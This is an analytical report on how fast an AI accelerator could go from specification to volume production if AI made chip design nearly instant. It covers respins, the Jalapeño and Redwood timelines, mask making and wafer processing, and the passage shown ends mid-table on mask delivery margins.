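# The minimum time from chip specification to volume production if AI made design nearly instant

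## What is being timed, and what counts as a minimum?

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. Data centres use thousands of them to train and run large AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design their own. Most of these companies send their finished designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company).

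Design usually takes longer than manufacture, and AI has begun to shorten it. OpenAI (2026) took its first accelerator, Jalapeño, from initial design to finished layout in nine months, using its own models for part of the work. Even if design took only days, manufacturers would still have to make, package and test the chip, and produce it in quantity. The question is how short the time from specification to volume production could then be.

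### The path from specification to volume

Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, divide the path into thirteen stages. For timing purposes nine are enough.

1. Specification. The company writes down what the chip must do, with targets for speed, power, size and cost. It also warns its suppliers how many wafers, memory stacks and packages it will want.
2. Design and verification. Engineers describe the chip's behaviour in code, check the code against the specification, and use software to turn it into a layout of transistors and wires. The checking (verification) takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with 604 participants.
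3. Tapeout. The company sends the finished layout to the foundry. The file once travelled on magnetic tape, hence the name.
4. Masks. The foundry adjusts the patterns to offset distortion in the printing optics, then makes the masks, the patterned plates that print the chip one layer at a time. A full mask set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars.
5. Wafer processing. The factory (the "fab") builds transistors and wiring on discs of silicon called wafers. This takes thousands of steps and, by Wong and colleagues' estimate, three to four months.
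6. Packaging. The manufacturer cuts the wafer into dies and joins the processor dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. TSMC's method, CoWoS, puts both on a shared layer of wiring, the interposer, and mounts that on a substrate.
7. Bring-up. Engineers power on the first working samples ("first silicon"), get software running and hunt for faults. A fault that software cannot work around means a respin: a new version of the chip, with some or all of the masks remade.
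8. Qualification. Test engineers stress sample chips with heat, humidity and temperature cycles, to show that the product will last.
9. Volume production. Output climbs until saleable units leave the line steadily, in the quantity the programme planned for.

### Three years, on several different clocks

The usual estimate for the whole path is about three years. Ishimaru gave that figure in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2024) for the time from concept design to product shipment, including nearly six months of wafer manufacture. Ishimaru works for Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker that hopes to compete on speed. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, said in Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026) that a company starting a design now "won't see silicon for three years". His estimate implies a longer total than Ishimaru's, since silicon comes back from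 the fab well before a product ships.

C.C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC (2026), gave an even higher estimate on a January call with investors: two to three years of preparation to use an advanced process, then one to two years to ramp up once the customer has approved the product. Wei was explaining why Intel would not catch up soon, so he had reason to stress the difficulty, and his wording leaves unclear whether the preparation includes design or comes before it. The low outlier is 18 to 24 months from the start of a project to installation in a data centre, which Jeff Dean of Google gave for machine-learning chips in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019).

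Much of the spread comes from when each person starts and stops counting. Jalapeño's timeline depends heavily on the starting point. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) counted about 16 months to tapeout because they started from the first hiring for the team.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* | Start of project | Installation in a data centre | 18–24 months |
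| Ishimaru | Concept design | Product shipment | About 3 years |
| Axios (Rasgon) | Start of design | First silicon | 3 years |
| TSMC (Wei) | Start of preparation for an advanced process | End of ramp | 3–5 years or more |
| OpenAI | Initial design | Tapeout | 9 months |
| Shan and colleagues | First hiring | Tapeout | About 16 months |

The end point is easier to leave unclear. OpenAI's announcement of Jalapeño lists "from design to production in nine months" among its headline points, but later describes the same nine months as ending at tapeout, which comes before the foundry makes any masks.

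This section distinguishes three endpoints: the first working sample, the first thousand units and steady volume. A working sample needs one good die in one good package. A thousand units need little more. The largest die a lithography machine can print in one exposure is 26 by 33 millimetres, and about 60 of those fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. If half of them work, a thousand single-die accelerators take about 33 wafers, not much more than the 25 that fabs carry in one box. The first thousand can therefore come from the same early batches as the first samples, provided the company ordered enough wafers. A million units a year would take about 33,000 wafers, plus matching memory and packaging, and at that scale the schedule depends on how much capacity suppliers can turn over to the new chip.

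The gap between these stopping points can exceed a year. Jalapeño taped out in late 2025 and was running OpenAI's coding software early in 2026 (ServeTheHome, *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026), but OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems in 2026 and greater capacity in 2027 (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). The totals run to steady volume, with earlier milestones marked, because steady volume is the stopping point that matters for the world's supply of computing power.

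### Instant design, with and without mistakes

If AI does all of the design and verification in a few days, a chip could still need one trip through the fab or several, depending on how good the design is, so there are two cases to consider. With *instant but fallible* design, AI works in days but makes mistakes as often as human teams do now. With *instant and faultless* design, the first chips back from the fab function as intended, meet their speed and power targets, and need no fixes.

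Human teams make a lot of mistakes. In the same survey, Siemens EDA found that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported success with first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. These figures may be biased, since Siemens sells verification software and the respondents graded themselves. Wang (2026) also cautions in *Between Spark and Silicon* that shifts in the mix of projects and in what people count as success make year-to-year changes hard to interpret. The low rate is still believable, because Wong and colleagues write that the first version of a chip, known as A0, rarely goes into production.

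Wang sets out the effect on the schedule in a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$E[T] = E[T_1] + \sum_k p_k D_k$$

Here $T$ is the total delivery time, $T_1$ is the time for a first pass without setbacks, $p_k$ is the probability of a particular setback (such as a respin), and $D_k$ is the delay it adds on average when it happens. Faultless design would remove the design-related terms from the sum. If design remained fallible, instant redesign would only partly reduce each of those delays, because the foundry would still have to make new masks and process new wafers. As a rough illustration, suppose 95% of designs need exactly one more trip through the fab, and each trip takes the three to four months given by Wong and colleagues. The expected delay is then 2.9 to 3.8 months, before counting the new masks or a second round of testing. Some real chips need several respins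 and others need only a small change to the wiring layers, so the delay for any one chip could be much larger or smaller.

A faultless design is hard to achieve, and a company could have one without knowing it. A formal proof can show that a design meets its written requirements but, as Wang points out, not that those requirements describe what the user wanted. Using several AI checkers does not help much if they all misread the specification in the same way. A company that does not trust its design will want to test real chips before committing to thousands of wafers, and this testing takes time even if it finds no faults.

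### Why subtraction gives the wrong answer

The obvious way to estimate the time left after design is to subtract design time from the usual three years. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tapeout as fast for a leading accelerator. Subtracting that from Ishimaru's three years leaves 12 to 18 months, or less if a team spends more of the three years on design.

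Wang's paper allows a second rough estimate. Wang divides the time a custom chip project takes to reach a qualified die into five shares: 15% for specification and coding, 35% for verification, 20% for integration and physical checks, 20% for fabrication, assembly and production test, and 10% for later testing and qualification. If the first three shares fall to zero, 30% remains, or about 11 months of a three-year project. But Wang made up the shares to illustrate a method, and they stop short of volume production, so the agreement with the first estimate is weak evidence.

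Both estimates treat the project's stages as sequential, but in practice they overlap. The finishing date depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. Suppose wafers take twelve weeks, package substrates take eight, and packaging needs both. If the two are made in parallel, packaging can start after twelve weeks rather than twenty. Halving the substrate time would save nothing, and halving the wafer time would save only four weeks, because packaging would still have to wait eight weeks for the substrates.

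Instant design also changes which tasks can overlap. Software teams now start work long before the chip exists, using emulators, which are large machines that imitate the chip's logic. They do much of this work while other engineers are still laying out the chip. If layout takes only a day, they can do it during the months of wafer processing instead, while engineers also build test boards and write test programs. These tasks lengthen the total only if they take longer than the wafer processing.

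Higher output does not necessarily shorten the wait for a chip. In Wang's example, a fab whose equipment processes 5% more wafers may not deliver any particular chip sooner.

### A new chip on an existing process

The chip under study is a new design, made in an existing factory on a process that the foundry already runs in volume. Building a new factory would dominate the schedule. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that construction takes two to three years, with "no shortcuts", and that ramping up production takes another one to two.

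A new process is also slow, and much of the delay comes before any chip can tape out. Designers work from a process design kit, the foundry's package of rules and models describing what its process can make. A production tapeout needs the final version of the kit, so even an AI that designs in a day would have to wait for it. According to Wong and colleagues, early customers of Intel's 18A process had a preliminary kit in September 2022, and the final kit came in July 2024. Intel launched its own processors on 18A in January 2026, 40 months after the preliminary kit and 18 months after the final one.

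A chip that stays on an existing process gives up some performance. TSMC's next full step, A14, enters volume production in 2028. Compared with the company's current 2-nanometre process, it offers 10% to 15% more speed at the same power, or 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, and close to 20% higher circuit density. If a chip is made without waiting for A14, any improvement has to come from its design.

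### Three minimums

How short the path can get depends on what one is allowed to change about the factories, so there are three minimums.

The existing-plant minimum is the shortest time today's factories could take if they gave one design priority at every step. Its wafers would go to the front of each queue, and other customers would wait longer. Fabs already offer this for "hot lots" and charge extra for it. In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, Negele studied the steps from tapeout to mass production on existing processes and concluded that firms could likely go faster if they spent more than is currently profitable. This minimum also assumes that the company has already secured its wafers, memory and packaging. That is a strong assumption in 2026, since Wei expected supply to stay very tight through 2027.

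The purpose-built minimum is the shortest time with factories designed for speed instead of for low cost per wafer. Rapidus is the closest real attempt. It aims to run every step on tools that handle one wafer at a time, so no wafer waits for a batch to fill. Ishimaru hopes that this, together with AI-assisted design and closer links between wafer production and packaging, will halve the time from design to delivery. This minimum assumes the factory is already built when timing starts. Otherwise, construction would add years, and the first chip would arrive later from the fast factory than from an existing slower one.

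The process-time minimum is the time the physical steps would take with no waiting between them. These steps are depositing films, printing patterns, etching, cleaning, measuring, and moving the wafer between tools, followed by the corresponding steps in packaging and test. No real factory achieves this minimum, because tools break down and wafers arrive at them unevenly. The minimum applies only to today's manufacturing process. A new process with fewer or quicker steps could take less time, but designers would have to wait for a new design kit.

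## What have AI-assisted chip programmes achieved so far?

All three minimums assume that AI can design and verify an accelerator in days. Nobody has publicly done this for a data-centre chip, but two projects from 2026 have made partial progress. Architect Labs had AI design a small accelerator, Redwood, in under two weeks, but has not manufactured it. OpenAI and Broadcom have manufactured a full-size accelerator, Jalapeño, but AI did only part of the design work.

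### Redwood: two weeks, without a factory

Redwood is an accelerator for robots, drones and other devices that run AI models on a tight power budget. Two human architects wrote its specification. Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that its AI system then generated everything else in under two weeks, including the design code, tests, formal proofs, firmware and kernels (small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic). The design code was at register-transfer level (RTL), which describes a circuit as storage cells and the logic that moves data between them on each clock tick. According to the company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), no human intervened below the specification level. The two weeks appear to exclude the time the architects spent writing the specification.

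Every part of the design, from single blocks to the whole chip, reached over 95% on two measures of test coverage. Code coverage is the share of the design's code that the tests exercise. Functional coverage is the share of listed situations that the tests create, such as a reset arriving while a buffer is full. Engineers want high coverage before they stop testing, but it does not prove that a design is correct. A test can exercise a line of code without detecting a wrong result, and the list can omit a situation in which the design fails.

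Wang gives the example of a buffer that must hold data until the next part of the chip is ready to receive it. A careless change can make the buffer accept an item it has no room to store. Tests in which the receiver never pauses would miss the lost data, and so would checks against a reference model based on the designer's misunderstanding. Redwood's AI wrote both the design and the test environments, so it could have made this kind of error. But Architect Labs had other safeguards, including its own formal proof software, and it reported finding no bugs when it first moved the design from simulation to hardware.

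That hardware was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can reconfigure by loading a new file. The FPGA version, Redwood Nano, runs at 250 MHz on an AMD device and can handle language models with several billion parameters. An FPGA is a good test of whether the logic works, and engineers can correct a fault by loading a revised file. It is a less reliable test of a manufactured chip's speed and power use, which depend on the layout and manufacturing process.

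Architect Labs says its system can regenerate, recheck and reload a design within 48 hours of any change to the specification. The company excludes full-chip runs, which are limited by the run time of the design software. After tapeout, the same change would require a respin and take months.

Redwood's performance as a manufactured chip is a projection. Architect Labs used its FPGA measurements to estimate how Redwood would perform on Samsung's 8-nanometre process. It compared the estimate with its measurements of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices whose chip is made on a process of the same class. Redwood's estimated throughput is 1.75 times the Jetson's, at 1.9 times lower power. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The company's list of what the AI generated does not include a layout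 for a factory, which is a large part of the work on an advanced chip.

AI has done layout for at least one small design. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that turned a 219-word requirements document into a design for a processor that can run Linux at 1.5 GHz. The agent took 12 hours and produced a GDSII file, which is the full blueprint of a chip (SiliconANGLE). In November, OpenAI also reported using its models to design a processor core from a specification.

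A data-centre accelerator takes much more design work. Jalapeño's compute die alone is as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Its package also holds stacks of HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, and a separate die for communicating with other chips. The links to memory and to other chips are partly analogue circuits, and Wang warns that a claim about digital logic does not cover analogue design or packaging. A company can avoid some of this work by buying interface circuits that a supplier has already tested on the same process. OpenAI relied on Broadcom for networking technology. Near-instant design of a full accelerator is much more plausible if parts like these are ready-made.

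### Jalapeño: nine months or sixteen

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the tapeout in November 2025, about 16 months after hiring began in mid-2024. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, OpenAI's engineers counted their nine months from the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome, so the count would have started around February 2025. In the seven months before that, OpenAI was presumably hiring and working out the architecture, which it had in concept by late 2024. The analysis also uses a figure of nine months, but for the time from tapeout to August 2026.

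The dates after tapeout come mainly from Shan and colleagues and from OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

| Date | Event | Months from tapeout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring begins | −16 | Shan and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | About −12 | ServeTheHome |
| About February 2025 | First RTL (counted back from tapeout) | −9 | ServeTheHome |
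| November 2025 | Tapeout | 0 | Shan and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI's coding software running | About 2–4 | ServeTheHome |
| June 2026 | Samples in the lab at target speed and power | 7 | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Second version (B0) in the factory | 9 | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | First deployment (planned) | 13 | OpenAI |
| Late 2027 | Most of the output (planned) | About 24 | Shan and colleagues |

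It is hard to say how much of the speed came from AI, because no second team designed the same chip without it. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI halved typical development timelines, which fits the 18 to 24 months that Futurum describes as fast for a leading accelerator. OpenAI credits Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon. Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the work, but also credit heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and an unusually able team. They consider Meta and Microsoft less successful, despite having run accelerator programmes for much longer. Jalapeño is therefore probably closer to the best case than to the average.

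Most of the gains OpenAI has measured are in circuit quality. AI assistance made the matrix engines, which do most of a neural network's arithmetic, about 10% smaller, and the vector units 8% smaller. OpenAI also reported better timing and power, without specifying the operating conditions. Smaller circuits leave room for more computing power on the same die, but the reduction in size doesn't measure how many weeks AI saved.

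Faster design work also let OpenAI's engineers make major changes up to the day they froze the RTL. This flexibility is useful because AI models change within months, while architects usually define a chip years before it reaches volume, as *Redwood* points out. If design took only days, a company could wait for the newest models before finalising its specification, and the chip would be less out of date when it arrived.

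AI also shortened some work after tapeout. OpenAI's engineers used its models to get three open-weight language models (ones that anyone can download) running well on Jalapeño within two months, although these models were not in the chip's original production plan. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts. This helps with bring-up, when a new chip can otherwise sit idle in the lab until its software is ready.

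### From tapeout to volume

Accounts differ somewhat on when Jalapeño's first samples arrived. OpenAI's timeline at Hot Chips shows its coding software running in early 2026, at most four or five months after tapeout. Shan and colleagues counted three months of bring-up on actual silicon by late August, which would put the first samples in late May, six months after tapeout. Samples were running in the lab by 24 June, when OpenAI announced the chip.

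These dates could be consistent if the early software ran on a simulator or emulator, or if Shan and colleagues left out some early lab work. The compute die may also have gone to the factory before November, because Shan and colleagues specify that the November tapeout was of the whole CoWoS design, not just that die. If so, the samples took longer than the dates suggest. Six months is a reasonable central estimate from the package tapeout, and seven is the upper limit.

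The samples ran at the speed and power OpenAI had planned for production, a good result for first silicon. Even so, OpenAI had a second version, B0, in the factory by August, with about 25% better performance per watt.

Reaching first deployment takes much longer than getting first samples. In August OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to start deploying it by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tapeout. As of early December there were no reports that deployment had begun. Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to collect reliability data with data-centre partners through January and to raise output gradually during 2027. Most of the output is due at the end of 2027, about two years after tapeout.

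The number of chips required helps explain the gap between first deployment and volume. OpenAI's next goal, according to Shan and colleagues, is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems. A rack of 128 chips and its host computers draw about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips, ignoring cooling. With about 60 dies per wafer, half of them good, that many chips would take roughly 2,700 wafers. OpenAI and Broadcom have announced a gigawatt-scale deployment, and a gigawatt would take about 27,000 wafers. A first deployment could need far fewer wafers than either.

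Nvidia's 2026 GPU generation, Rubin, is a useful comparison for Jalapeño because its compute dies are about the same size and both chips use the same TSMC process and HBM4 memory. Nvidia completed Rubin's package tapeout in October 2025, a month before OpenAI completed Jalapeño's. The cloud company CoreWeave had results from engineering samples by July 2026, and complete systems were starting to ship to customers in late August. Rubin therefore took ten months from tapeout to first shipments, compared with at least 13 months from tapeout to deployment for Jalapeño.

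Jalapeño has the record design time but has been slower after tapeout. Nvidia's experience probably explains part of the difference. It has taken many generations of GPUs through testing and production, while Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip and its team had to write the software from scratch. Access to packaging capacity may also have contributed.

Rubin also reached first shipments in ten months, so the minimum time to first shipments from existing plants can be no longer than that. But the October date has the same weakness as Jalapeño's November date, because Rubin's dies may have taped out earlier than the package. Any head start would have to be added to the ten months. First shipments are also not steady volume, so Rubin does not yet show how quickly a company can get from tapeout to full output.

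### What is left of design

Vendors of chip-design software advertise much larger speed-ups than OpenAI's. Synopsys has reported reaching checked RTL up to 50 times faster, and Cadence has announced productivity gains in other early design tasks. Wang warns against extrapolating from these figures or multiplying them together. Each covers a selected task, and the vendors use different baselines and count different things as finished.

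If a task takes up a fraction $f$ of a project's time and AI makes it $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

In Wang's example, AI makes a task 20 times faster, but the task takes only 20% of the project's time, so the whole project gets only 1.235 times faster. For Jalapeño, a real chip, the planned schedule runs about 34 months from first RTL to the end of 2027. Design took nine of those months, so $f$ is about 0.26. Instant AI design would have cut the project to 25 months, making it only 1.36 times faster, and only if wafers, memory and packaging had all been available nine months earlier.

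Design has a similar limit, because once AI does the engineers' work, much of the remaining time goes on running software. Synthesis software converts RTL into logic gates. Placement software decides where each gate goes, and routing software draws the wires between them. Timing software checks that every signal arrives within its clock cycle at a range of temperatures and voltages. Other programs check that the foundry can print the layout and that every part of the chip gets enough power. A single run on a large chip can take many hours or even days, and a failed check sends the design back to an earlier step.

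AI can read a run's results and start the next run immediately, while a human team might not look at them until the next morning. OpenAI and the software company Synopsys are building a specialised model that will operate design tools (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). Operating the tools better would reduce the number of runs, but each run would still take time. This is why Architect Labs could not promise the full chip in 48 hours, even though Redwood is far smaller than Jalapeño.

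If one pass through layout and checking took three days and an accelerator needed five passes, design would take at least 15 days, however quickly the AI worked between passes. Engineers can shorten this by dividing the chip into blocks and working on them in parallel. This suits accelerators, which contain many copies of the same core, so software can lay out one core and repeat it. But the final checks on the whole chip can only start after the last change.

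The cost of a change depends on how many checks it invalidates. Wang models this as

$$T = \frac{G}{s} + H + O + \Lambda V$$

where $G$ is the time to write the change without AI, $s$ is the speed-up from AI, and $H$ is the time for coordination and review. $V$ is the time to run every check, $\Lambda$ is the share of checks that the team must repeat, and $O$ is the time spent tracking which old results still hold. Wang uses invented numbers in which a change without AI takes 100 units: 20 to write, 10 to review and 70 to check. If AI writes the change 20 times faster, the total falls only to 81. If the team can also reuse three-quarters of the old checks, at a tracking cost of 4, it falls to 32.5. But if the change affects the whole chip, tracking does not help and the total is 85.

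Changes of this last kind can look small, but editing a single line of code that controls a signal reaching many parts of the chip can shift the placement and timing of circuits far away. AI could therefore save a lot of time by choosing architectures that keep changes local, though the extra buffers and boundaries this requires might make the chip somewhat larger or slower.

Computing capacity can also become a limit, because AI can propose designs faster than the tools can check them. Wang gives a simple condition for avoiding an ever-growing queue:

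$$\frac{\lambda q\, E[C]}{m} < 1$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of designs proposed per day, $q$ is the share that go on to compute-heavy checks, $E[C]$ is the average number of machine-days each of those designs needs, and $m$ is the number of machines. If AI proposes 100 designs a day and sends a tenth of them to a check that takes two machine-days, the company needs more than 20 machines. Software licences can run short in the same way. A company that badly wanted a chip could buy more machines and licences, so these shortages are less of an obstacle than the length of a single run.

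AI may also make the runs shorter. It could write faster design tools, or learn to predict their results well enough that only the most promising designs need the slow checks. OpenAI already does something similar to predict software performance, using a simulator that matches Jalapeño's measured performance to within 5%. But a quick estimate cannot replace the final checks, especially if its errors are largest for designs that barely meet their targets.

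The specification could also hold up design. Wang gives the example of an instruction to "preserve throughput", which could mean one transfer on every clock cycle in steady operation, an average rate when traffic comes in bursts, or a guaranteed delay when the receiver is busy. An AI could implement one of these meanings correctly and still deliver the wrong chip. If it asked the architects instead, the schedule would depend on how soon they answered.

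OpenAI's engineers said at Hot Chips that the specification for Jalapeño converged during design, as they simulated workloads, measured the results and changed the plan. AI could go through the same cycle much faster, but people would still have to decide what they wanted, for example how much speed to give up for lower power. If a company needs to see trial designs before it can make those choices, some of the design work comes before the specification is finished, and a timeline measured from the finished specification would leave out that time.

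A few weeks is therefore a safer allowance than a few days for AI to design a full-size accelerator, at least with today's design tools. Even a few weeks assumes a settled specification, ready-made interface circuits and plenty of computing capacity. The difference between days and weeks is small compared with Rubin's ten months from tapeout to first shipments.

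## How long after tapeout can the first wafers start?

At the pace of today's mask makers, a fab can start the first wafers about two to four weeks after tapeout. The full set of masks takes months, but a wafer needs only one mask at a time, so the fab can begin with the first few while the mask makers finish the rest. How much AI and faster processors could shorten the wait depends on how much of mask making is computation rather than physical work.

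### From layout to mask

Each mask is about 15 centimetres square and carries its pattern at four times the final size. The finest layers use 13.5-nanometre extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which reflects off the mask onto the wafer. Many other layers use 193-nanometre light, which passes through the mask.

The first step is to compute the mask shapes. Light blurs small shapes, so a mask that copied the layout exactly would print rounded corners and lines of the wrong width. Optical proximity correction (OPC) software splits the outline of every shape into short segments, simulates what the mask would print, and moves each segment to reduce the error. It excludes moves that would make the mask impossible to manufacture, then simulates again, often more than a dozen times. A newer method, inverse lithography, calculates a freeform mask shape from the desired print. It gives better results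 but needs far more computing. Some users report that a single mask occupies more than 10,000 processor cores for several days, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

Next, mask data preparation software converts the corrected shapes into instructions for the writing machine, usually by splitting them into simpler pieces. For 7- to 10-nanometre masks, this took mask makers more than 21 hours on average, according to Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative surveys report increased optimism for EUV and new photomask trends* (2017). Mistakes in this step were the leading cause of returned masks.

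The remaining steps are physical. The mask maker uses electron beams to write the pattern into the light-sensitive coating (the resist) on a blank plate. A developer washes away part of the resist, and etching removes the film that was beneath it. The mask maker then inspects the pattern, repairs any defects, inspects the repairs, cleans the mask and ships it to the fab. The trip is often short because chipmakers' own mask shops produce most EUV masks, as Chan-Uk Jeon, a former head of mask development at Samsung, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations* (2025).

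Making an EUV mask starts with an extra step, which is to find every flaw in the blank so that the pattern can avoid those that cannot be repaired later. This does not have to delay a new chip, because a mask shop can map blanks before it receives any design.

### What GPUs have sped up

GPUs can now do the optical correction much faster than ordinary processors (CPUs). *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested cuLitho, Nvidia's software for this work, against a production flow on CPUs. On 25 test layouts, cuLitho was 34 times faster on average. Adding an AI model that predicts a good starting shape for the mask halved the number of correction rounds and raised the speed-up to 57 times.

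These figures are for masks corrected only for perfect focus. When cuLitho also allowed for small focusing errors, it was 24 times faster than a CPU flow that still corrected only for perfect focus. On real wafers, the extra correction let the patterns tolerate 35% more focusing error. The layouts covered 22 square millimetres in total, less than 3% of the area of the largest die, so a full-size accelerator would be a much bigger test.

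Earlier attempts gained less because they moved only part of the work to GPUs. Simulating the light takes about half the total time, so making it instant would only about double the speed. The same limit applies to AI in chip design. To get past it, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also had to speed up the geometry calculations, such as finding where shapes overlap and measuring the gaps between them. They expect the same routines to cut chip layout checks from days to hours, which would shorten design as well.

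Gains in production look smaller so far. TSMC's use of cuLitho has improved cost effectiveness or cycle time by 20% to 50% compared with CPUs, according to an Nvidia announcement quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Now Pays Its Biggest Customer NVIDIA, Pulling CUDA-X Into the Fab*. It is unclear from the wording how much of that gain is in time. A foundry may also prefer to use the gain to spend less on computing or make more careful corrections.

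A foundry in a hurry can finish mask correction sooner by using more processors. Nvidia estimates that correcting a typical mask set takes 30 million CPU hours or more. Spread over 80 masks, that is 375,000 hours each on average, or about a day and a half on 10,000 processors. The most complex masks would take longer. If the foundry corrects the masks for the first layers first, the mask shop can start making those masks while the foundry corrects the rest.

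### Why writing still takes half a day

Faster computing does little for the electron beam. The resist needs a certain electric charge on each square centimetre before it reacts, so the writing time cannot be shorter than

$$t = \frac{D A}{I}$$

where $D$ is the dose (the charge per unit area), $A$ is the area to expose and $I$ is the total current of the beams. The obvious remedy is more current, but electrons repel each other, so crowding them together blurs the pattern. According to *Multi-beam mask writer MBM-2000PLUS* (2022), a paper on a machine from the Japanese company NuFlare, this exposure can be the main bottleneck in writing.

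Machine makers have solved much of the problem by using many beams at once. The latest machine from the Austrian company IMS has 590,000. *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026) reports that this machine writes 2-nanometre EUV masks more than ten times faster than the older single-beam type. All three work for IMS, but multi-beam machines are clearly faster. In the mid-2010s, complex masks took 18 to 72 hours to write, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Market Heats Up*.

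The eBeam Initiative (2020), an industry forum for electron-beam technology, reported that multi-beam machines took an average of 12.14 hours to write a mask. Newer machines are only slightly faster. One that NuFlare released in 2023 for 2-nanometre masks takes 10.5 hours at a dose of 200 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Newer machines have a higher beam current, but finer patterns need less sensitive resists and therefore a higher dose, which cancels much of the time saved. About half a day per mask is therefore a reasonable estimate for both 3 and 2 nanometres.

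### Inspection and repair

Inspecting and repairing a mask now takes longer than writing it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, lithography consultant Harry Levinson called inspection and repair the biggest technical bottleneck. The mask maker has to scan the mask, confirm which suspected defects are real, repair them and check each repair, and may have to repeat these steps.

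A single optical scan of an EUV mask takes only three to five hours, according to Averroes, which sells inspection software, but optical tools miss the smallest defects. Electron beams can find those, but scanning a whole mask with one beam can take many hours or even days. Using many beams is harder for inspection than for writing. A mask writer only has to get electrons to the resist, while an inspection tool has to collect the electrons that come back and work out which beam each came from, as Levinson explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *Curvilinear Masks Push The Limits Of Inspection And Metrology*.

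AI can help between scans. Inspection tools flag many harmless variations as defects, and software that sorts them reliably would save people from reviewing them all. Better simulation could also show which defects would print on a wafer, so the mask maker repairs only those. Neither would make the scan faster.

Skipping mask inspection would be too risky for an accelerator. Its die can fill the whole area a mask prints, so a serious defect on the mask would appear on every die of every wafer.

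### Eleven days for a mask, months for a set

Public figures for single-mask turnaround time are old. A 2017 survey by the eBeam Initiative found an average of almost 12 days for 7- to 10-nanometre masks. Its 2019 survey found 11 days for roughly the same class, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Comparable figures for 3 and 2 nanometres are hard to find. The initiative's 2025 survey collected opinions instead, and respondents ranked mask writing as the top priority for investment, with inspection and repair close behind (eBeam Initiative (2025)).

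EUV masks could well take longer than 11 days on average now. In a 2022 survey, 70% of respondents expected EUV masks in 2024 to take longer than the most advanced 193-nanometre masks took at the time (Semiconductor Digest, 2022). Faster writing machines should have had the opposite effect. Twelve days is a reasonable working estimate, but it could be off by several days.

The number of masks in a set is also uncertain. Samsung uses 20 EUV layers at 3 nanometres and plans to use a number in the high twenties at 2 nanometres, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. SemiAnalysis puts TSMC's first 3-nanometre process at about 25. Most of the other masks are for 193-nanometre light. An older SemiAnalysis article puts the total for leading-edge chips at more than 60 layers, each with its own mask. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Aki Fujimura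 of the mask software company D2S recalled that some sets had over 100 masks before EUV, because one fine layer could need two or three. The examples below assume a round 80 masks.

People in the industry often quote two to three months for a full leading-edge set, though it is hard to trace that figure to a measurement. It fits a turnaround of 12 days if the masks come out one after another. For a set of $N$ masks,

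$$T_{\text{set}} = T_{\text{mask}} + \frac{N-1}{r}$$

where $T_{\text{mask}}$ is the turnaround of one mask and $r$ is the number of masks finished per day. With 80 masks and a 12-day turnaround, finishing one mask a day gives 91 days, and finishing 1.6 a day gives 61.

Those are low rates. At 12 hours per mask, one writing machine can expose almost two masks a day, so the two to three months would use only part of one machine's time. To estimate a large foundry's computing needs, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues assume it handles 30 full-size layers a day. At that rate, the data for 80 masks would take less than three days. A set probably takes months because it shares machines with other customers' orders and nobody gains much from rushing a mask the fab won't need until later.

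### Starting before the set is complete

Suppose the mask shop receives the first corrected layer on day 0, delivers the first mask on day 12 and then delivers one a day. The wafers start on day 12 and take 1.5 days per layer, or four months for 80 layers, which is the top of the range that Wong and colleagues gave for wafer processing. The table compares this with a fab that gives the wafers priority and takes 0.8 days per layer.

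| Mask | Delivered | Needed at 1.5 days per layer | Margin | Needed at 0.8 days per layer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Day 12 | Day 12 | 0 | Day 12 | 0 |
| 25th | Day 36 | Day 48 | 12 days | Day 31 | −5 days |
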